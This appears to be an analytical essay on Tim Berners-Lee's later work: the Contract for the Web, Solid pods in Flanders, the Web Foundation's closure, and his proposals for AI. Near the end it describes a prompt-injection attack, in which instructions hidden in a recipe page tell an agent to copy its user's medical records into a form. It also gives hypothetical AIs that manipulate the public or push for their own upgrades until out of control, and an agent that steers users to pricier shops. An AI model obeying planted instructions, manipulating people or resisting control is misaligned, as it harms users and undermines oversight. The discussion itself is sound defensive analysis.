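His main remedy in 2019 was the Contract for the Web. He had launched it the previous November at a technology conference in Lisbon, with a short set of principles that Fortune (2018) called "light on details". The full text was due in May 2019 and came out that November. More than 80 organisations helped write it, guided by a core group of ten that included the French and German governments, Wikimedia, Google and Microsoft, according to the International Institute of Communications. It has 76 clauses under nine principles, three each for governments, companies and citizens.

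| Who | Principle | One of the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Ensure everyone can connect | 1 GB of mobile data for at most 2% of average monthly income by 2025 |
| Governments | Keep all of the internet available | Enforce competition law and promote open standards |
| Governments | Protect privacy and data rights | A right to obtain, correct and move one's data |
| Companies | Make the internet affordable and accessible | Support community networks in neglected areas |
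| Companies | Respect privacy and personal data | Collect only the data needed for a stated purpose |
| Companies | Develop technology that supports the best in humanity | Assess and address risks such as misinformation |
| Citizens | Create and collaborate | Translate material into minority languages |
| Citizens | Build respectful communities | Stand up for people who suffer abuse |
| Citizens | Fight for the web | Press politicians and companies to comply |

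Some of these commitments, especially those on access, are precise enough to check, but the clauses on the advertising model are much looser. In the Contract for the Web (2019), companies promise to limit the data they collect to what is necessary for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". If targeted advertising counts as a legitimate purpose, a company can keep collecting whatever data the advertising requires. Companies also promise to promote "innovative business models" that respect privacy, but not to adopt one. Facebook could therefore sign without giving up the advertising business it depended on.

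It did sign, as did Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Reddit, along with critics of these companies such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The launch statement, Contract for the Web (2019), counts more than 160 organisations and says that Germany, France and Ghana had signed the founding principles. A month later the total had passed 1,100, according to the Web Foundation's *Over 1,000 organisations back the Contract for the Web in first month* (2019), though the only government it named as a backer was Ghana's.

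Critics objected most often to the presence of Google and Facebook, which also helped to fund the project. In a column on TechCentral, Leonid Bershidsky wrote that their endorsements were reason enough to dismiss the plan, and that he would believe in their good intentions when they signed up to Berners-Lee's own Solid project. A reader of the launch statement feared a "(digital) paper tiger". Berners-Lee told the Associated Press that "having them in the room is really important", because a plan made without the technology companies would lack clout. That is a reasonable argument for inviting them, but a less convincing reason to expect them to comply, since the Contract was not binding.

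The foundation knew it needed a way to make signatories keep their commitments. One organisation told Telecoms Tech News that it had not signed because it still had questions about enforcement. In December 2019 the foundation announced that backers would have to show progress to keep their status. The Web Foundation's *Turning Words into Action* (2020) set out a five-year plan in which signatories would assess themselves and upload their evidence for the public to search. The Contract for the Web (2020) promised that anyone would be able to see how companies such as Facebook and Google "stack up against each other". The scheme would still have relied on companies' assessments of themselves, with embarrassment as the main penalty.

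The public comparison does not seem to have appeared. The list of pages on the Contract for the Web site includes the Tech Policy Design Lab, a policy workshop from the same plan, but no database or accountability platform. The foundation closed in September 2024, before the five years were up. In their farewell letter (Web Foundation, 2024), Berners-Lee and Rosemary Leith wrote that the threats to the web had increased and that he would now concentrate on Solid. The page has a link to the Contract at the bottom.

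### Matthew Butterick's attack

The harshest response to the Contract came from Matthew Butterick, an American typographer, programmer and lawyer. His *Please go away, Tim Berners-Lee* argued that the web's inventor was presenting himself as its saviour while avoiding responsibility for what had happened at W3C. Browser makers could afford its substantial fees and had the staff to fill its committees, so they came to dominate the body that wrote their standards, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them. He considered the copy-protection decision of 2017 the low point. In 2013 he had proposed disbanding W3C, but he now said Berners-Lee's retirement would be enough.

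In the 2018 letter, Berners-Lee accuses the dominant platforms of blocking competitors, and Fortune reported that in the days before the Contract's launch he said the technology giants might need to be broken up. Butterick's claim that he "still seems to think Big Tech can do no wrong" is therefore untrue. The complaint about W3C is stronger. Berners-Lee had defended the copy-protection decision by arguing that W3C could not stop companies from doing what they wanted, but his 2018 and 2019 letters do not discuss the consortium's record.

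His own defence also raises a doubt about the Contract. Browser makers have a commercial reason to follow most of W3C's standards, because a browser that cannot display ordinary pages loses its users. A company that signed the Contract and ignored it faced no such penalty. More than two years later, Butterick added that the Contract had "withered", which seems about right. He also wrote that Berners-Lee had "more recently" founded a start-up with a murky purpose, but the start-up, Inrupt, already existed when Butterick published his original attack.

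### Online abuse of women and girls

In 2020 Berners-Lee wrote that the Contract could not achieve its aims while the web was "not working for women and girls". The Independent reported that harassment, sexual abuse and threats were forcing women out of jobs and causing girls to skip school (*World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee says "the web is not working for women and girls"*). More than half of the young women in a survey released with the letter had experienced abuse online. He called governments' and companies' response "too slow and too small", according to the press release published by the SafeToNet Foundation (2020).

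He demanded that governments and companies treat the problem as a top priority that year, publish data on what women experience, and design policies and products using evidence from women of all backgrounds. He also demanded that governments pass laws against the perpetrators and give the police the means to enforce them, and that everyone else speak up when they see abuse.

The Tech Policy Design Lab took up online gender-based violence in 2021, and Facebook, Google, TikTok and Twitter promised better reporting systems and more control over who could contact or reply to a user. The Web Foundation's *Progress by social media platforms* (2022), which relied mostly on the companies' own announcements, found that after a year two of the four had announced more detailed settings for such control worldwide. The Web Foundation's *Strengthening Accountability for Online Gender-Based Violence* (2022)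 concluded that a global accountability mechanism was needed. Five weeks later Elon Musk bought Twitter, and by the end of the year he had dissolved its council of outside safety advisers.

Lawmakers have done more. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize cyberstalking and the sharing of intimate images without consent by June 2027. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

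### Young people offline and universal broadband

Berners-Lee and Leith devoted the 2021 letter to young people, a year into a pandemic that had moved many schools online. According to figures they cited, as reported by NBC Washington, a third of people aged 15 to 24 had no internet access, and only a third of under-25s had a connection at home. Both figures can be true because many young people had only a phone. Berners-Lee and Leith wanted governments to provide universal broadband by 2030, which they estimated would cost $428 billion over ten years, according to Axios' *Tim Berners-Lee*. Divided among the 3.7 billion people then offline, that is $116 each, or less than $12 a year. Berners-Lee compared the effort to bringing electricity to every home.

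The number of people online has grown quickly since these letters. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet, 76% of the world's population, compared with about half in 2018. Among people aged 15 to 24, 86% are online, so the proportion of young people offline has fallen from a third to about a seventh. In low-income countries, however, only 32% of people are online.

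Building more networks would not be enough to reach the remaining two billion. A 3G signal or better covers 97% of the world's population, while 24% are offline, so at least seven in eight offline people live within range of one. Price is part of the reason they are offline. In 2018 Berners-Lee wrote that in some countries 1 GB of mobile data cost over 20% of an average monthly income. ITU now puts the global median for a basic mobile data plan at 1.2% of income, but at 6.1% in the least developed countries, three times the limit that the Contract set for 2025.

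Berners-Lee warned in 2018 that without serious investment "the last billion will not be connected until 2042". That still looks plausible. The share of people online rose by two percentage points in the past year, and at that rate it would reach 100% in 2038. But by ITU's rounded head counts, the number offline fell by only about 100 million, and at that rate everyone would be online only in 2046. The last people to connect are also likely to be the poorest and most remote. Even the faster rate would bring the share to only 84% by 2030, well short of universal use.

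Berners-Lee was wrong to say that the UN declared internet access a human right in 2016, "on par with clean water, electricity, shelter and food". He was apparently referring to the UN Human Rights Council's resolution *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2016). The resolution affirmed that the rights people have offline, especially freedom of expression, also apply online. It condemned governments that deliberately cut off access, and asked states to "consider" policies aimed at universal access. It did not declare access itself a right or compare it to water or food. The difference matters because a government can obey a ban on shutdowns without spending anything to connect people who lack access.

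Berners-Lee's later letters are more accurate on this point. In 2019 he wrote of a responsibility to make sure the web "is recognised as a human right". In 2021 he and Leith argued that "we must recognize internet access as a basic right" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021).

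## The 2024 letter, and what he has said about AI since

Berners-Lee published his next letter on 12 March 2024, three years after the previous one. He wrote that the web had encouraged collaboration, compassion and creativity in its first decade, but had helped to erode them in the past decade. Most of his complaints repeated those of 2017 and 2018, but he was now more confident that a replacement was already emerging. His main example was Solid, his own specification for personal data stores, or pods. He believed that pods had already reached every citizen of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium.

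### Two problems and two causes

In the letter, Berners-Lee described two connected problems. The first is the concentration of power in platforms that try to keep users "hooked" and make money from their viewing. The second is the market in personal data, which lets companies build detailed profiles, target advertising and ultimately control what information people see. He thought the platforms' business model was especially dangerous in a year of many elections, and he wanted less polarising content. However, experiments on social media feeds have found only small effects on polarisation.

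He blames the web's leaders for lacking diversity and giving way to "capitalist forces", and regulators for falling behind the technology. The complaint about regulators is easy to support, since the EU's Digital Markets Act had begun to bind the largest platforms only five days before the letter. The complaint about leaders is harder to assess because he does not explain how a more diverse group would have resisted the same pressure for profit.

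He also misdescribes his 2019 position, writing that he had called out dysfunction caused by the self-interest of several corporations. In the 2019 letter he named three causes, including criminals and well-meant designs, and warned against blaming any one government or social network. His description fits the 2018 letter better.

Berners-Lee mentions AI only twice in the 2024 letter, first in a passing reference to "the AI revolution" and then to say that its rapid advance "has exacerbated these concerns", without explaining how.

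He hopes for businesses built on people's intention instead of their attention. A site that sells attention earns more the longer visitors stay, while a service built on intention would earn money by helping them do what they came to do, such as find a pair of shoes, and leave. But Google's search advertising already works partly this way, and Google still became a monopoly. One of his examples of the new approach, the programmers' site GitHub, has belonged to Microsoft since 2018.

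Denny Vrandečić, who founded the open database Wikidata, responded in *35th birthday of the Web* on his website, Simia. He agreed with the call to back "morally courageous leadership" but found it "a bit vague". That seems fair, since Berners-Lee asks governments for "forward-thinking legislation" and asks citizens to demand "higher standards" without naming any laws or standards. The Contract for the Web, which he cites, was at least specific in places.

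Vrandečić was also annoyed that the letter had appeared on Medium, a large blogging platform, though he admitted to discussing it on Facebook. The Medium copy had more than 10,000 reactions, while the Web Foundation's page showed none. The visible response was therefore to the copy on which Berners-Lee disclosed his role at Inrupt.

### How Solid works

Solid separates an application from the data it uses. The records are in the user's pod instead of a company's silo, and applications have to request access to them.

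Inrupt gives the example of a job seeker in Flanders who wants to show a diploma to a recruitment agency. She first logs in through her Citizen Profile, the government's online account. She then creates a pod, which is storage space on a server, and agrees to let the Flemish government upload her diplomas to it. In Solid generally, a user has a WebID, a web address that identifies them to any application, so they do not need a separate identity for each one.

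The agency asks to read them. Lotte picks her nursing diploma, leaves out her other certificates and allows access for 30 days. The server records this permission. Whenever the agency's software requests a file, the server checks who is making the request and whether a valid permission covers that file, then sends it or refuses. If Lotte finds another job on day ten, she can withdraw the permission, and the agency's next request will fail.

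Sharing data from a pod could reveal less than the usual methods. A landlord who wants proof of income normally gets a payslip, which also contains information about the tenant's employer or family. A pod could supply only the gross wage, and the landlord could trust the figure because it came from the payroll office.

Lotte cannot take back what the agency has already read. If it copied her diploma on day two, her decision on day ten does not affect the copy. European privacy law may require the agency to delete it, but she could rely on that law without a pod. A platform can also still record what people click on while they use it, and it can refuse to serve anyone who withholds permission, which is the kind of all-or-nothing terms Berners-Lee objected to in 2017.

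A pod also doesn't remove the need to trust whoever runs the server. Berners-Lee accepted this in a November 2025 interview for the podcast Decoder, published by The Verge as *Sir Tim Berners-Lee doesn't think AI will destroy the web*. He said the difference is that the company looks after the data in a standard way, so other services can work with it.

Even that is difficult. *Let's talk about pods* (Verborgh, 2022) explained that the first application to write to a pod decides how to arrange the data, and later ones have to know where to look. For instance, if a running app saved each run as a separate file, a health app that expected a single training diary would find nothing. Verborgh called this a main reason applications struggle to reuse each other's data, and wanted developers to stop thinking of a pod as a set of documents.

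The larger obstacle may be commercial. In *Confused by SOLID*, Dodds (2024) found the project so slow that he crossed it off his list of things to watch. A reader replied that organisations do not want people to own their personal data because it is too valuable. A small competitor might welcome access to the history a customer has built up elsewhere, but a dominant platform would give away one of its main advantages by sharing it.

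### Pods in Flanders

Berners-Lee wrongly writes in the 2024 letter that in Flanders "every citizen now has their own POD". Jan Jambon, then head of the Flemish government, had announced the plan four years earlier. Inrupt, which supplied the software, says that all 6.5 million citizens "will be able to receive" pods as new uses come in. Lotte's case also suggests that not every citizen had a pod, since she needs to create one.

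Flemish sources, which call pods "vaults", also describe them mostly as a plan. The Flemish Government's *More privacy than ever* presents them in the future tense. *SolidMonitor 2023* (2024), a survey of Flemish attitudes, found that seven in ten people liked the idea of personal data vaults and half could see themselves using one in future. Neither figure had changed since the year before.

Athumi, a public data company, became responsible for building the vaults. Belga's *Flemish government launches data company Athumi* reported that, at the company's launch, the plan was for Athumi to supply the technology and for itsme, an existing identity app, to offer the vaults to the public. Athumi's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), announced the launch of a Solid platform and nearly a million data transactions by more than 5,000 companies.

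Athumi has grown since then, but pods may not be the reason, as it also handles data that businesses exchange with each other. Its *Sovereign Data Spaces* (June 2026), a slide presentation by its managers, counted 13,396 connected organisations and more than 23 million transactions. The company put its benefits at €86.8 million against costs of €18.5 million. The presentation has no figure for citizens with a pod, and one slide calls pods "not a silver bullet".

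Four months later Drimble's *Elke Vlaming een datakluis* (2026), a Dutch-language news item, reported that Athumi still had no vault ready after three years and tens of millions of euros in starting capital. Its headline said that nothing had come of Jambon's dream. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 launch, or with Inrupt's description of a "Personal Data Safe" tab that citizens can already open. Perhaps Athumi built the platform and a few services such as diploma sharing, but never the general-purpose vault that Jambon had promised. Either way, universal adoption had not happened by October 2026, let alone March 2024.

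Berners-Lee has become more cautious. He told Decoder that the Flemish government "now interfaces with citizens" through Solid-compatible wallets, without claiming that everyone had one. He also said that Solid was ready for developers and would be ready for the general public "in a year or so". The Open Data Institute, which Berners-Lee also co-founded, reports that Inrupt has run pilots with Britain's National Health Service and the BBC (ODI, 2024). The BBC project gave users a small data wallet for watching programmes together.

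### The end of the Web Foundation

In the 2024 letter, Berners-Lee promised that the Web Foundation would continue to support the people building alternatives. The foundation's board closed it six months later. In its farewell letter, he and Leith explained that nearly 70% of the world was now online, up from just over 20% in 2009, and that many other organisations were defending users' rights, so he could concentrate on Solid.

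The decision moved his effort from a charity to a technology that his own company, Inrupt, sells, and the farewell letter does not mention the company. One safeguard is that Solid is an open specification, so competitors can build on it without paying Inrupt, although Inrupt's own server software is not open source. Another is that the Open Data Institute took over stewardship of Solid in October 2024, according to Wright (2025). Work also began that month on bringing part of the specification into W3C's formal standards process.

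### An AI with a duty to its user

Berners-Lee had connected pods with chatbots before he wrote the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that in February 2023 he predicted everyone would one day have a personal assistant like ChatGPT, and that better personal data storage would make such assistants more useful. For example, an assistant with access only to the public web cannot plan a family's meals around an allergy.

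In an essay for the Guardian in September 2025, he argued that such an AI should owe its user the kind of duty a doctor or lawyer owes. He told Decoder that these professionals must serve the interests of the client, "not of the person who pays them".

The difference matters most when an AI agent spends money. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes. One shop sells a suitable pair for $95 and pays the agent's maker a 10% commission, while another sells the same pair for $80 and pays 2%. The maker earns $9.50 from the first sale and $1.60 from the second, so it has a reason to build an agent that chooses the more expensive shop. An agent with a duty to the user would have to choose the cheaper one. The example also shows a gap in the 2024 letter, because an agent that steers people toward whichever shop pays its maker most could serve them as badly as a feed that sells their attention.

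Doctors stay honest partly because patients can sue them and licensing bodies can end their careers, not just because they take an oath. For AI, a law would have to place the duty on the company and give somebody the means to inspect its agents, since a user who paid $15 too much might never notice.

### How Charlie is meant to work

Inrupt's attempt at such an assistant is called Charlie, a name Berners-Lee has used for years for an imagined AI that works for him and not for a corporation. In the Decoder interview, he said Charlie could read everything in a user's data wallet and act for them. In June 2026 he described it to the news agency AFP as a filter between the user and models such as ChatGPT or Claude. New Vision's *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026), which carried the AFP interview, reports that Charlie looks at a question, selects what information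 to send and will "tweak" personal details so that the model gets a picture but cannot identify the person.

An invented example shows why this can work. A 52-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, living in a city of 250,000, asks what to eat before a marathon. About 125,000 of the city's people are women. If one in 80 of them is 52, and one in 200 of those has type 1 diabetes, only about eight women fit her description, so she would be easy to find even without her name. Charlie could replace the city with a country of 11 million people and her age with "in her fifties". If one woman in seven is in her fifties, about 3,900 women would fit the new description, and the advice about food should be nearly as good.

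Other questions are harder to disguise. If she asks for a diabetes clinic near her home, the question has to include roughly where she lives. Several harmless questions may also identify her when combined, and rewording them doesn't hide who she is if she is logged in to ChatGPT under her own name. Charlie would have to send them through an account shared by many people.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well Charlie handles any of this. In November 2025 Berners-Lee said that Inrupt had built a version of Charlie, but seven months later AFP reported that the company was still working on it.

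Charlie's other job creates a security risk. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, a discussion paper for the consortium's members, Le Hegaret (2026) warns about agents that can see private data while they read untrusted pages. An attacker can hide instructions in ordinary text, such as a recipe, telling any visiting agent to copy its user's medical records into a form, and a badly protected agent might obey. An assistant with access to a whole wallet could leak more than one with access to little data. Berners-Lee would prefer the data and the AI's computation to stay on the user's device. That would keep them from the AI companies, but it would not by itself stop an agent from following instructions on a malicious page.

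### AI answers and the money behind websites

In the Decoder interview, Berners-Lee described a way AI could damage the web that he had not mentioned in 2024. If people get their answers from an AI and stop following links, websites lose their advertising revenue and "that whole model crumbles".

In another example with invented figures, a recipe site gets 100,000 visits a month from search engines. At $20 of advertising per thousand visits, it earns $2,000 a month, and it costs $1,500 to run. If AI answers reduce those visits by 40%, it earns $1,200 and loses $300 a month. Its costs may also rise, because AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages, use its server without bringing in advertising revenue.

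A drop of that size is realistic. Le Hegaret reports that some heavily crawled categories of site lost up to 40% of their human visitors in under a year. In 2026, people accounted for less than half of the traffic on the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, for the first time. But estimates of AI's share vary widely. DataDome, a security company, attributed only 1.7% of requests on its network to AI in June 2026, and Le Hegaret cautions that such figures cover different parts of web traffic and are not directly comparable. Cloudflare and DataDome sell protection against bots, which gives them a reason to stress the problem.

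Berners-Lee has blamed advertising for clickbait, but he told Decoder that he had never opposed the commercialisation of the web and that advertising had been an important part of it. A small site that depends on visitors from search has more to lose from AI than Facebook, which people open directly. AI could therefore increase the concentration of power he complained about in 2024.

He pointed again to micropayments, one of his suggestions from 2017. The web's rules have long included an error code for "payment required", and W3C has tried several times to develop a payment system. Micropayments might work for crawlers even though they did not for people, since software can follow a budget without stopping to decide whether each page is worth a cent. Cloudflare has already begun blocking AI crawlers for sites that want payment. Berners-Lee was uneasy about one central company having so much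 control, although he accepted that its chief executive might prefer a government or a consortium to take on that role.

He was less consistent about whether the market can fix the problem. His interviewer, Nilay Patel, asked what would happen to a delivery company like DoorDash if customers dealt only with their own AI agents. Berners-Lee replied that an agent might favour companies that share order histories with the user's wallet, and that markets generally find ways to arrange incentives. This explains why a company might share data, but not how it would survive if agents forced it to compete on price alone. Later, Patel asked whether market forces could get big companies to store data in an open, standard way. Berners-Lee answered, "I cannot see it happening", and mentioned regulation for interoperability. The second answer is more convincing, given Solid's slow progress.

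### A CERN or a W3C for AI

Berners-Lee has proposed two kinds of institution for AI. In the Guardian essay, he called for one of them, a "Cern-like not-for-profit body" to drive international AI research. He wanted this model because CERN had let him give the web away, and he could not imagine a big technology company being so generous.

Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objected that developing the web took only a few salaries and the existing internet, whereas AI takes far more resources. The objection is good against the comparison with the web but weaker against the comparison with CERN, because CERN's member states spend more than a billion Swiss francs a year on it. But leading AI companies spend much more, so a public laboratory would struggle to match them.

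In *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn't be afraid of AI*, Berners-Lee asks for an institution devoted to AI safety, where leading researchers would work on keeping powerful systems under control. He imagines an AI that runs a company's public relations and learns to manipulate the public, or one that serves as chief executive and argues for its own upgrades until it is out of control. His letters had traced most of the web's harms to people and business models, but in these examples the danger comes partly from the AI's own goals. A safety laboratory might not need to train the largest models, but it would need their makers to let it study them. Asked on Decoder whether AI companies could be persuaded to accept constraints, he replied, "It's really hard. I don't see it happening."

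The other model is W3C. Berners-Lee told AFP that AI has nothing like it, so AI's pioneers have missed the benefits of collaboration. W3C has been taking on part of this role. It published a report on AI's effects on the web in 2024, and Le Hegaret, who heads its technical strategy, now wants it to become "the venue where AI and web stakeholders discuss" the change. He proposed this for members to debate at their annual meeting in Dublin in October 2026, where, according to W3C (2026), they also held a workshop on AI and society.

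Le Hegaret is mainly concerned with how agents use the web. Every major AI platform now has a browser or some way of using one, though many people had expected agents to bypass web pages and connect directly to companies' systems. Browsers already handle logins and security, and they let a person step in. W3C's standards therefore matter to AI companies. Its groups could work on how an agent obtains its user's consent or who is liable for its mistakes, but they would not decide how powerful a model may become.

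Berners-Lee's account of W3C's early success suggests why the second task is harder. He persuaded rival companies to adopt common standards by arguing that one web would grow enormously while many small ones would each die. The same argument could also persuade companies to agree on standards for agents, which are of little use if websites cannot recognise or trust them. But it gives a company much less reason to limit its most powerful model, because a chatbot can be useful and profitable even if it has no rivals to connect to.
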